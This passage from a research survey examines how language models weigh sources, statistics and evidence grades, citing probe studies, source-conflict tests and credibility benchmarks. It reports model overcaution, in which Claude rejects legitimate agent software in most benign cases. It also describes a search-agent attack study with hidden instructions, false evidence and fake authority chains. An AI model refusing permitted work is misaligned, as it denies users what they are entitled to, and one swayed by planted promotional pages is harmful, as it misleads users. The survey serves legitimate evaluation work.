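*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models on FactBank, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The models had to produce the triples of source, event and label for 280 sentences from a written description of the task, without fine-tuning. In the better of two set-ups, a small specialised model first picked out the events. The best F1 was 78.9% for the author's own commitments, from o1, and 25.3% for everyone else's, from DeepSeek R1.

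FactBank treats the author as the outermost source, so even "Armature says the robots cut errors" counts as nested. A score of 25% would then seem to mean that good models could not understand ordinary newspaper sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the Santa Clara results.

Much of the conflict comes from the marking. Murzaku and Rambow counted an answer as correct only if the source, event and label all matched FactBank exactly, and FactBank has some odd conventions. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", for example, the source would be just "Inc." When they had GPT-4o convert the models' answers into that style, DeepSeek R1's score rose from 17.5% to 25.3%. Also letting GPT-4o see the correct source names raised it only to 27.1%. In some of the remaining errors, FactBank's answer was "it" and the model gave the company's name, which would be more useful to anyone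 grading claims.

Models also often depart from FactBank's convention for future events. In Murzaku and Rambow's account, someone who says that a thing will happen is uncommitted to it unless the wording shows how probable it is, but models often answered "certain" or "probable". On claim 2, FactBank's convention would treat the two people as uncommitted about the closures, although they state them flatly. The models' answer would be more useful to a grader who wanted to separate "will close" from "may close".

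Still, conventions can't explain all the errors. DeepSeek R1 named the wrong source 123 times and missed 77 events. The Santa Clara test is more lenient than this one, since it accepts any statement close enough in meaning to the students' version. These models' true ability on simple attributions was probably much closer to the Santa Clara scores.

Neither test shows how models handle a chain like the one in claim 5. Murzaku and Rambow don't give a separate score for longer chains. Such chains can't occur in the Santa Clara scheme, because when a person cites a study, the instructions count only the person as the source of the statement.

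### Sellers look like any other company

The published definitions give roughly these labels for the warehouse claims:

| Claim | *FactAppeal* | Santa Clara |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Injuries fell 8% | Official | Named organization |
| 2. Northfield will close three warehouses | Unnamed; active participant or null | Anonymous source |
| 3. Robots cut picking errors by 40% | Active participant | Named organization |
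| 4. Warehouse robotics is a $30 billion market | Fact without a source | Not a sourced statement |
| 5. A university trial confirmed the 40% | Active participant and expert document | Named organization |

Neither scheme has a category for an interested party. Under the Santa Clara definitions, the statistics office, the company selling the robots, and an unnamed spokesperson for either would all have the same source type. *FactAppeal* separates the office from the company, but Armature would share a label with Northfield and anyone else directly involved in events. A model could get every source type right and still give a reader no reason to trust the injury count more than the sales figure.

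The missing information, "which sells robots," could go in the Santa Clara justification field or under *FactAppeal*'s tag for a source's attributes. The large models did worst on the justification field. But they did best when the explanation came right next to the statement, as it does for Armature, so they might well have copied this one. They would have had a harder time if the article had introduced Armature as a robot seller in the opening paragraph and quoted it near the end. Even a program that has copied "which sells robots" still has to work out that a robot seller gains when people believe its robots prevent errors.

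A story in the Santa Clara collection about a Vermont bill against hairstyle discrimination has both problems. Saudia LaMont, a state representative who argued for the bill, cited a 2023 study which found that 66% of Black girls in mostly white schools report such discrimination. Both the human labellers and Claude 4 Sonnet recorded LaMont as the source, as the instructions require, with "named person" as the type. Under justification, the human labellers put that she spoke during a preliminary vote on the bill, and Claude left the field empty. Neither recorded under type or justification that the 66% came from a study or that LaMont wanted the bill to pass. A grader needs separate entries for these two facts, because the study makes the figure stronger than an ordinary remark in a debate, while her support for the bill is a reason to check how she described the study.

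## Asking a model how strong the evidence is

The easiest way to grade a claim's support is to ask a language model. A tester could show a model the claim that Armature's robots cut picking errors by 40% and ask whether the claim's support is high, moderate, low or very low. If the model answers "high" even though the support is weak, it may have detected the weakness without reporting it, and a better prompt or some light training might then bring it out. Otherwise, the model has to learn to tell strong support from weak, or the grade has to come from somewhere else.

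### Reading a grade from a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that a researcher fits to those numbers. The researcher runs thousands of graded claims through the model, saves the activations at the last token of each claim, and looks for weights that separate the well-supported claims from the weakly supported ones. For a claim with activations $h_1$ to $h_n$, the probe computes

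$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the fitting. The model itself doesn't change. The researcher then tries the probe on claims that played no part in the fitting.

Researchers often score probes with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen well-supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen weakly supported one. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect probe gets 100%.

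Suppose warehouse claims 1, 2 and 3 are better supported than 4 and 5, and a probe gives the five claims scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Six pairs contain one better-supported and one worse-supported claim, and the probe orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 83. Its only error is scoring the $30 billion market above the leak about Northfield. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, because only the order matters. With four grades of support, a researcher can compute an AUROC for each grade against the rest and average them.

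### Stated grades against probed grades

Tayebi Arasteh compared the two approaches on the 20,611 graded clinical claims described earlier. The 22 models all had publicly downloadable weights and ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training and four had training in step-by-step reasoning. Each model had its own probe, fitted on 14,425 claims and tested on 3,093. Each model was also prompted to rate the evidence behind each test claim, once with no examples and once with eight graded examples.

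| Median across models | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the recorded grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The probes' median AUROC was 71.8. The stated grades were no more accurate than picking one of the four grades at random, which would be right 25% of the time. The no-examples figures exclude six models because they gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the required format.

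The accuracy row makes the probes look better than they are, though. Nearly half of the test claims are graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would score 48.5%. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and the probes do have a real lead on those.

About 96% of the grades belong to claims from Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trial reports. Software estimates how likely each trial is to have a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that estimate and graded the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". One of the sample claims graded "very low" is that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones. A reader couldn't tell from that sentence alone that the trial ranked in the bottom quarter. The probes had thousands of examples from which to learn how the grades relate to the wording, while the models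 had eight at most. So the gap partly measures what the probes learned during fitting, not only what the models failed to express.

The "high" grade has a different problem: 395 of its 513 claims are the overturned medical practices mentioned earlier, labeled with the grades they had before the trials that overturned them. In the published example, a trial finds that lockable pesticide boxes did not reduce poisonings, and the text ends "This is a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning." If a model read this and rated the evidence for the boxes "low", its answer would be scored as wrong, though most people would agree with it. A probe could also pick out these claims by the word "reversal" or by their length, since they are typically 130 words long and the Trialstreamer claims are typically 22.

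### What the probes were picking up

Tayebi Arasteh tested for this kind of shortcut. A simple classifier that used no language model, only counts of words and short strings of letters, reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than any of the 22 probes. Adding the activations to the word counts made the result worse for all 22 models. The probes did use more than the crudest cues, since they scored about 11 points higher than a classifier based on length, hedging and how common the words were. But once the analysis removed whatever the word counts could predict, the remaining correlation with the grade was only 0.11, and not statistically significant in any model.

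The probes also generalised poorly. When fitted on two of the grading systems and tested on the third, they had a median AUROC of 52.0, which is close to chance. On medical topics left out of the fitting, the median was 58.0, but scores ranged from 38.7 for excessive drinking to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores came from topics where nearly all the claims had the same source, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source. The labels may explain some of the failure, because a band of an automated bias score and an expert panel's recommendation don't really measure the same thing.

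The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the best probe. This is easier to explain if the probes were detecting vocabulary than if they were detecting a judgment about evidence, which ought to be better in larger models.

In the signal's favour, it did not simply detect truth. In a subset where grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the activations that best matched grade predicted truth with an AUROC of 50.4, about chance. The subset had only two grades, drawn from different sources, which weakens the evidence, but the result still counts against the idea that the probes merely found claims the models "believed".

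A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. When Tayebi Arasteh pushed six models' activations along the grade direction, their expressed certainty changed no more than with a random push. Similarly, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes could read a model's own confidence even at places where altering the activations had no effect.

The results therefore show only that the wording of these claims correlates somewhat with their grade labels, and that 22 small and mid-sized models failed to use this correlation when given a short prompt asking for a grade. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or light training might narrow the gap. The models also saw each claim without the document behind it, so they couldn't check how many patients a trial had or who paid for it, whereas a model grading the warehouse article could read that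 Armature sells robots. The study included no frontier models, so it can't show how well the best current systems would do.

The confidence a model states does seems to differ from the confidence a probe can read. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model gave a 93% chance of being right were right 70% of the time, while a probe's estimates stayed close to the actual frequencies. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fitted a confidence probe on one set of trivia questions, and the probe remained fairly accurate on other factual question sets. Probes can also detect a publication's reputation, at least for the eight news outlets in *Brand-as-Memory* (2026). But neither confidence in an answer nor a newspaper's reputation is a grade of how well a claim is supported, and signals closer to such a grade look more fragile. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*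 (2026), probes could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when a model read a source alone, but not when it was combining several sources, and models sometimes endorsed a source even after flagging an impossible figure in it.

### Giving frontier models the evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) fills two of those gaps by testing frontier models and by showing them the evidence. Its dataset has 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. Other hypotheses are about which genes cancer cells need to grow and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. With each hypothesis, a model is given up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and must state the probability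 that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a real experiment whose result the model doesn't see.

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 73.7 and 75.2. Their probabilities were much less useful. Igoe and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $\theta$, which is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for an unsupported one:

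$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses in the test were true, so a program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Neither frontier model did significantly better than that. The hypotheses were true more often than the models predicted.

The test's design may partly explain these results. Only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data are significant, but the test was balanced at 50%. A model that correctly expected most such hypotheses to fail in the original data would therefore underestimate how many succeed in the test. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their probabilities but made their rankings worse.

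Training helped more. A classifier that Igoe and colleagues built from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model much smaller than the frontier ones, reached an AUROC of 82.0 and a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained it on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, perhaps because all three areas had the same 50% balance, but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't carry over. That resembles the clinical probes' failure on unfamiliar grading systems, although this classifier had experimental results to work from.

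Revealing the results one at a time also showed how far each one moved a model. The researchers compared each change in the odds a model gave with the change that the outcomes justified, and summarised the comparison as a number, $\beta$, which is 1 when the changes are the right size. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a model that moves from even odds to 4 to 1 should have moved only to 2 to 1. Every model tested had a $\beta$ below 1, meaning that it tended to overreact. The untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning first, had a $\beta$ of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. The best trained version reached 0.89, and the frontier models fell in between.

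Models also differed from expert biologists about which results mattered. In the drug experiments, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way. The frontier models also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the genome, which are only indirect evidence about any single gene.

This task differs somewhat from grading how well a claim is supported. The models estimated whether a hypothesis was true from tidy records of measurements, with no statements from unnamed officials or salesmen. A model could do this well and still miss that Armature has an interest in its own 40% figure.

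### Reaching the same conclusions as Cochrane

Polzak and colleagues used real studies and the conclusions that Cochrane's reviewers drew from them. Their 284 questions come from 100 reviews and ask, for example, whether strokes are more common, less common or equally common with one treatment compared with another. A model reads the studies behind the review and chooses one of five answers, including "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

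Average accuracy rose with each step up in the GRADE certainty of the evidence, from very low to high. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack scepticism about poor studies, and one of their examples supports that reading. A trial compared daily coronavirus testing of school contacts with ten days of isolation. The reviewers called daily testing's effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and none of the 24 models got it right.

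The overall trend is harder to interpret. Models did worst on questions whose answer was "uncertain effect", and those answers are more common where the evidence is poor. A general tendency to avoid answering "uncertain" could therefore produce much of the trend, even in a model that judged each study sensibly. The models were also given the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies. For the rest they had just the abstracts, which often leave out the flaws that worry a reviewer.

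DeepSeek V3 answered 92.45% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41.21% when none did. But DeepSeek V3 also determined whether each study agreed, by answering the question from that study alone. The split therefore partly sorts questions by whether they were already easy for DeepSeek V3.

In a second version of the test, the models were prompted to record each study's design and give it a level of evidence from a standard table before answering. Their accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

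### Where to get the grade

Someone building a system that needs grades can ask a model for them, train a separate classifier, or supply them from outside.

Asking a model works better when the questions are specific. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a checklist. They agreed with people most on a study's design and type of data, and less on its sampling and analysis. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgments of bias matched Cochrane's 57.5% or 70% of the time, depending on which effect of the treatment they were assessing.

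Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini exactly matched the human consensus rating 64.5% of the time, but two human reviewers matched each other only 81.2% of the time. Experts who appraised cancer papers for *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) completely disagreed on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of rating-scale items. For the warehouse article, it therefore makes sense to show the model the whole text and ask for the five fields rather than a single level.

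A separate classifier takes little compute to run on millions of claims. If word counts predict the grade better than activations do, as they did in the clinical study, there is no practical reason to use the model's activations. However, the classifier needs graded examples from the same kind of text it will be used on, and a claim's vocabulary can throw its grade far off. "A university trial confirmed its figure" sounds like strong evidence, and a classifier trained on medical abstracts would probably score it well above the leak about Northfield. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Tayebi Arasteh also fitted probes to flag claims with low or very low grades, and they were right about 70.6% of the time, while flagging every claim would have been right 72.9% of the time.

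Grades from outside the model are best where they exist, as they do for treatments that Cochrane has reviewed, and specialists can create new ones. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026), curators rate each piece of evidence by what would make them stop accepting it. They accept a "high" item unless evidence of comparable strength contradicts it, and a "medium" item only if an independent source or a different type of evidence supports it. This definition would suit news fairly well, since an editor could apply it to a leak without knowing any statistics. But expert grading is slow, so an article published this morning won't have been graded yet.

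*GUIDE* (2026), a system for writing clinical guidelines, combines the approaches. Two AI agents separately rate the certainty of the evidence, and a human expert steps in when they disagree. This lets experts focus on the hard cases, but it won't catch a mistake that both agents make, which is a real risk if they run on the same model. A borrowed grade also stops applying if a model changes the claim, for example by shortening "slightly reduces pain" to "stops pain".

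## Testing whether models give better-supported claims more weight

Researchers usually test whether a model weighs claims by their support by giving it documents that disagree and checking which one it follows. In the earlier example, where Armature's figure was 40% and an independent test's was 12%, the model's answer should be close to 12%.

One answer proves little, because the model might have chosen 12% because it read that number last or because it sounded more realistic. A tester should ask again with the documents in the opposite order, and again with the figures swapped, so that Armature claims 12% and the independent test found 40%. If the model gives the independent test's figure every time, the source must be making the difference. Using invented companies and people also helps, since the model can't have learned about them in training.

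Earlier research on conflicting documents focused more on their content than on who wrote them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues studied relevance and style but not the identity of the source, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert point out in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026).

### Government agencies, newspapers and strangers

Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, buildings, companies and so on. A model sees two small tables that differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and has to choose answer A or B. It then gets the same question with an invented source named above each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media account. The measure is how far the names move the model:

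$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

If a model gives answer A a 50% chance without sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% baseline removes any preference the model already had for answer A itself.

All 13 models had downloadable weights and between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. All 13 also favoured a claim with any named source over one marked "No source available", which is encouraging for cases like the $30 billion market figure. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers did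 better, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

It is less clear why the models favoured government sources most. The researchers matched each agency to its subject, so a "Civil Registry" might be the source for a person's details. The models may have favoured the registry because it records births and so is well placed to know, which is a better reason than its being official, but the test can't distinguish between these reasons.

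The ranking was easy to overturn. When Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from a single social media account, every model favoured the account, and the average preference moved by 30 percentage points. It moved by 34 points when the two tables came from different accounts, but by only 6 when two accounts shared one table. So the models responded mostly to seeing the table twice, rather than to the number of accounts behind it. If several websites reprinted Armature's press release, a model like these could easily favour the 40% figure over a better one that appeared only once.

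An instruction to consider the credibility of the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They kept one copy unchanged as the "teacher" and trained another, the "student", to give the teacher's answers even when one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised this quantity:

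$$L = 0.2\,D(T_{\text{once}}, S_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\,D(T_{\text{once}}, S_{\text{repeated}})$$

Here $T$ is the teacher, $S$ is the student, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer because of a repeat.

The student model trained on conflicts between claims from newspapers and claims from individuals. The test used two new types of source, government agencies and social media accounts. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a government claim conflicted with a claim that had no source. Without repetition, the preference for the government claim also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

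This fix is useful but narrow. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's ranking, so if the teacher gives too much weight to the wrong sources, the student will too. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have worked just as well in their setting. Duplicates are harder to remove on the web because sites reword each other's stories.

The models also chose a letter without any reasoning, which isn't how people use them. But asking a model directly which source is more credible can't replace the test, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was significantly opposite to its behaviour.

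### The same source with better-looking evidence

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley of Amazon kept the sources the same and changed how one of them presented a claim. Each test is a chat thread among colleagues who need to estimate the share of customers a start-up keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's residents who have a disease. A senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party each offer an estimate, and the model then gives its own. Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

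The Source Preference Index shows how far the model moved towards the analyst:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\text{model's estimate} - \text{consensus}}{\text{analyst's figure} - \text{consensus}}$$

The consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. An index of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In one published example, the consensus on customer retention was about 82%, the analyst said 49%, and Sonnet 4.5 was heading for an estimate of 52–55%. With 55%, the index is

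$$\frac{55 - 82}{49 - 82} = \frac{-27}{-33} = 0.82$$

so the model went 82% of the way from the consensus to the analyst. (That both numbers are 82 is a coincidence.) The analyst had reported a 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values, of 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 customer accounts, nobody could be that precise. Sonnet's reasoning included the words "Something seems off", and it gave the analyst significant weight anyway.

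Pradhan and Goley tried six presentations. In one version, they asked each model only which source it would rely on most, in case a precise number was biasing the estimates towards it. The table gives the range across the six models when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| How the analyst presents the estimate | Model relies most on the analyst |
|---|---|
| Bare number | 7–36% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 62–98% |
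| Suitable method, valid statistics | 78–100% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable method in technical language, no statistics | 16–64% |
| Unsuitable method in technical language, with statistics | 26–78% |

Much of this is sensible. An analyst who describes a suitable method deserves more weight than colleagues who only state a number, and most of the models gave little extra weight to jargon that didn't fit the task. But the fourth row shows a problem in the main test, where adding impossible statistics to a suitable method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Impossible statistics should not have increased it at all, and arguably should have reduced it.

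When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, the models often identified the flaw. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so a review counted as a success only if it named the specific flaw.

| Scenario | Impossible statistic | Reviews that named the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | Interval of 74.97–75.03% from 2,400 accounts | 95–100% |
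| Advertising | p-value of 0.00003 from 14 regions | 0–23% |
| Disease | Correlation of 0.97 between the model's estimates and clinical data | 20–97% |

The flaw in the advertising analysis takes some work to find. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the advertising did nothing. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the method can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported a p-value one-tenth of that minimum.

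A model that misses this flaw in a review is unlikely to allow for it in a chat thread, so the 74% average includes both cases where the model couldn't spot the flaw and cases where it could but didn't use that knowledge. The retention scenario is the fairer test. There, Opus 4.5 relied most on the analyst 94% of the time when the analyst gave no statistics, but only 52% of the time when the analyst gave the impossible interval. Sonnet 4.5 also gave the analyst less weight, going from 81% to 72%. Haiku 4.5 rose from 51% to 76% and Qwen from 18% to 39%, although both had almost always caught the flaw in review.

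Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Asking them to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered their trust in the impossible figures, but also in valid ones. The researchers also tried a checklist that named the kinds of error to look for, but writing one requires knowing the errors in advance. They concluded that prompts make models more sceptical of everything instead of more discerning. Their figures suggest a slightly better result than that. The table shows the index with and without the checklist.

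| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. GPT-5.4's trust in the impossible figures fell by nearly half, while its trust in the valid ones fell very little. Sonnet's trust in the valid figures fell much more, so a user who relied on it would have lost a good deal of sound evidence. In OLMo and Qwen, the checklist raised trust in all the figures, including the impossible ones.

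Further standard training doesn't seem to fix this. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo 3 at four stages of training. It became better at telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones, but the difference between its responses to valid and impossible statistics stayed close to zero, at 0.02 to 0.06 on the index.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The result most relevant to Armature is in an appendix. Some of the chat threads disclosed a conflict of interest for the analyst, the outside institution or the third party. Disclosing this changed the index by 0.018 across all six models. Describing a suitable method with valid statistics, instead of giving only a number, changed it by 0.445, about 25 times as much.

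Taken at face value, this suggests that "which sells robots" would barely change how much a model trusts the 40% figure. But most of the disclosures were much harder to understand than that. One analyst's message ended "Same model I built when I sourced them", which hints that the analyst had originally recommended the start-up. Another disclosure said that a customer "came in on the B", meaning that it had invested. Some disclosures read more like credentials. For example, one said that the analyst's model had predicted the spring surge before the state's own surveillance did, and a reader might reasonably trust that analyst more.

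The average may also combine disclosures that should have opposite effects. A conflict of interest on the analyst's side should lower the index, while one on the institution's side should raise it, because the institution is part of the consensus. Pradhan and Goley don't state whose disclosures the 0.018 covers. If it covers everyone's, the effects could partly cancel.

Still, the models don't seem to have thought much about conflicts of interest. The analyst's message contained a disclosure in half of the threads, but one of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen reasoning traces and found a conflict of interest mentioned in only three. A better test would state the interest plainly, as the warehouse article does, and vary nothing else.

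### Ignoring a source that has no rival

In the conflict test, the model always has a better source to follow. But the warehouse article contains no alternative to the $30 billion market figure, so a model that ranks sources well might still repeat it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested both situations in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy). They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* down to fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan and unattributed conspiracy rants. Each document came with a web address or a note that its source was unknown.

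In one task, the model answered a factual question when only an unreliable document contained an answer. In the second, a reliable document also contained an answer, slightly different from the unreliable one. In the third, the model wrote a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. The instructions always warned the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction, came from 4chan or had no attribution.

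| Model | Only an unreliable source | Reliable source disagrees | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% | 5–25% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always preferred an encyclopedia to a piece of fan fiction, but when it had only the fan fiction, it took a government agency's budget from the story. So the models were far better at comparing sources than at rejecting an unreliable one. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes called a source unreliable but used it anyway. While planning one summary, it wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source", then mentioned a grant programme that existed only in the story.

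The scoring is too strict because it rewards models for discarding weak sources, when describing them is sometimes at least as good. In the first task, any response except declining to answer counts as a failure, presumably including "a fan-fiction story puts the budget at $9.5 billion". In the second, reporting both figures counts as wrong, even though "the encyclopedia has $11 billion and an unattributed page has $9.5 billion" would be a good answer to many questions.

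The documents' style may also have hinted at the right answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the conflict task with real news articles, pairing a Reuters story with one on the same subject from an unreliable site and adding a small contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from an average of 20% to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9% to 24%. In many of its failures, Gemini said it didn't know, including one case where it had recognised Reuters as the more trustworthy source. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

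### Promotional claims in search results

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder version of the problem. They planted promotional pages among real search results and checked whether a model recommended the promoted product or service. The test covered 13 models and 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with six kinds of planted material. The attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash.

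The kind of material mattered a great deal. On average across the 13 models:

| Planted material | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| False evidence, hidden in a page | 2.4% |
| A search preview that doesn't match its page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

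The last kind has the same structure as Armature's claim about the university trial, with a longer chain of sources. The pages look like independent support, but their information all comes from one interested party. A model that checked where each page got its information would have counted one source instead of three.

Success rates rose with the number of different supporting pages, but repeating the same page had no effect. Schuster and colleagues found the opposite. The models in the search study are newer and wrote full answers after reading web pages, whereas Schuster's chose between two letters, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. If newer models do ignore plain repetition, their remaining weakness is that they can't easily tell several sources from one source presented in several forms.

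These rates don't measure how often a user's search will go wrong, because Chen and colleagues replaced up to three of the ten results themselves, assuming that the attacker had already got the pages into the top results. Even when attacks using the fake authority and its citations failed, 15% of the answers moved noticeably towards the promoted product without recommending it.

A model with a low score may also reject legitimate software. In a small side test about installing add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate piece of agent software, in eight of ten cases that contained no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, accepting fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

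### Partisan sites that look like local news

Political groups use a simpler method, publishing campaign material on sites that resemble local newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 such sites had covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results, which NewsGuard's analysts published in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the partisan sites, and only one labeled a site as partisan. The share of answers citing the sites ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

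NewsGuard chose subjects that the partisan sites had written about, so the rate of almost half doesn't apply to election questions in general. On some local races, a chatbot may find little else. Citing such a site isn't necessarily a mistake, since a campaign is a good source on its own candidate's promises. The figure of one in 168 is more damaging, because an answer that uses campaign material should identify it regardless of how NewsGuard chose the question.

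NewsGuard has an interest in these numbers too. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and *Politico* did not repeat the audit. Under the rule used earlier for the warehouse claims, the audit's rating would start at high and drop one level because of NewsGuard's interest.

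A later investigation by the US broadcaster NPR supports the general finding but not the 48.2% figure, because it looked at different sites and questions. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) describes asking ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put one Democrat first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about that candidate. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), 19 of ChatGPT's answers, about half, cited the network that the *Beacon* belongs to. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which shows that a chatbot can do better.

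NPR couldn't find out who ran the network. A model reading the *Beacon* would find no disclosure, so it would have to infer the publisher's interest from the fact that a supposed local newspaper covers only one person. Someone who read only one article couldn't make that inference.

In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots and search engines handled foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines, though the criteria for failure differed. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or accepted a false premise, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Both linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

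### Whether officials should win

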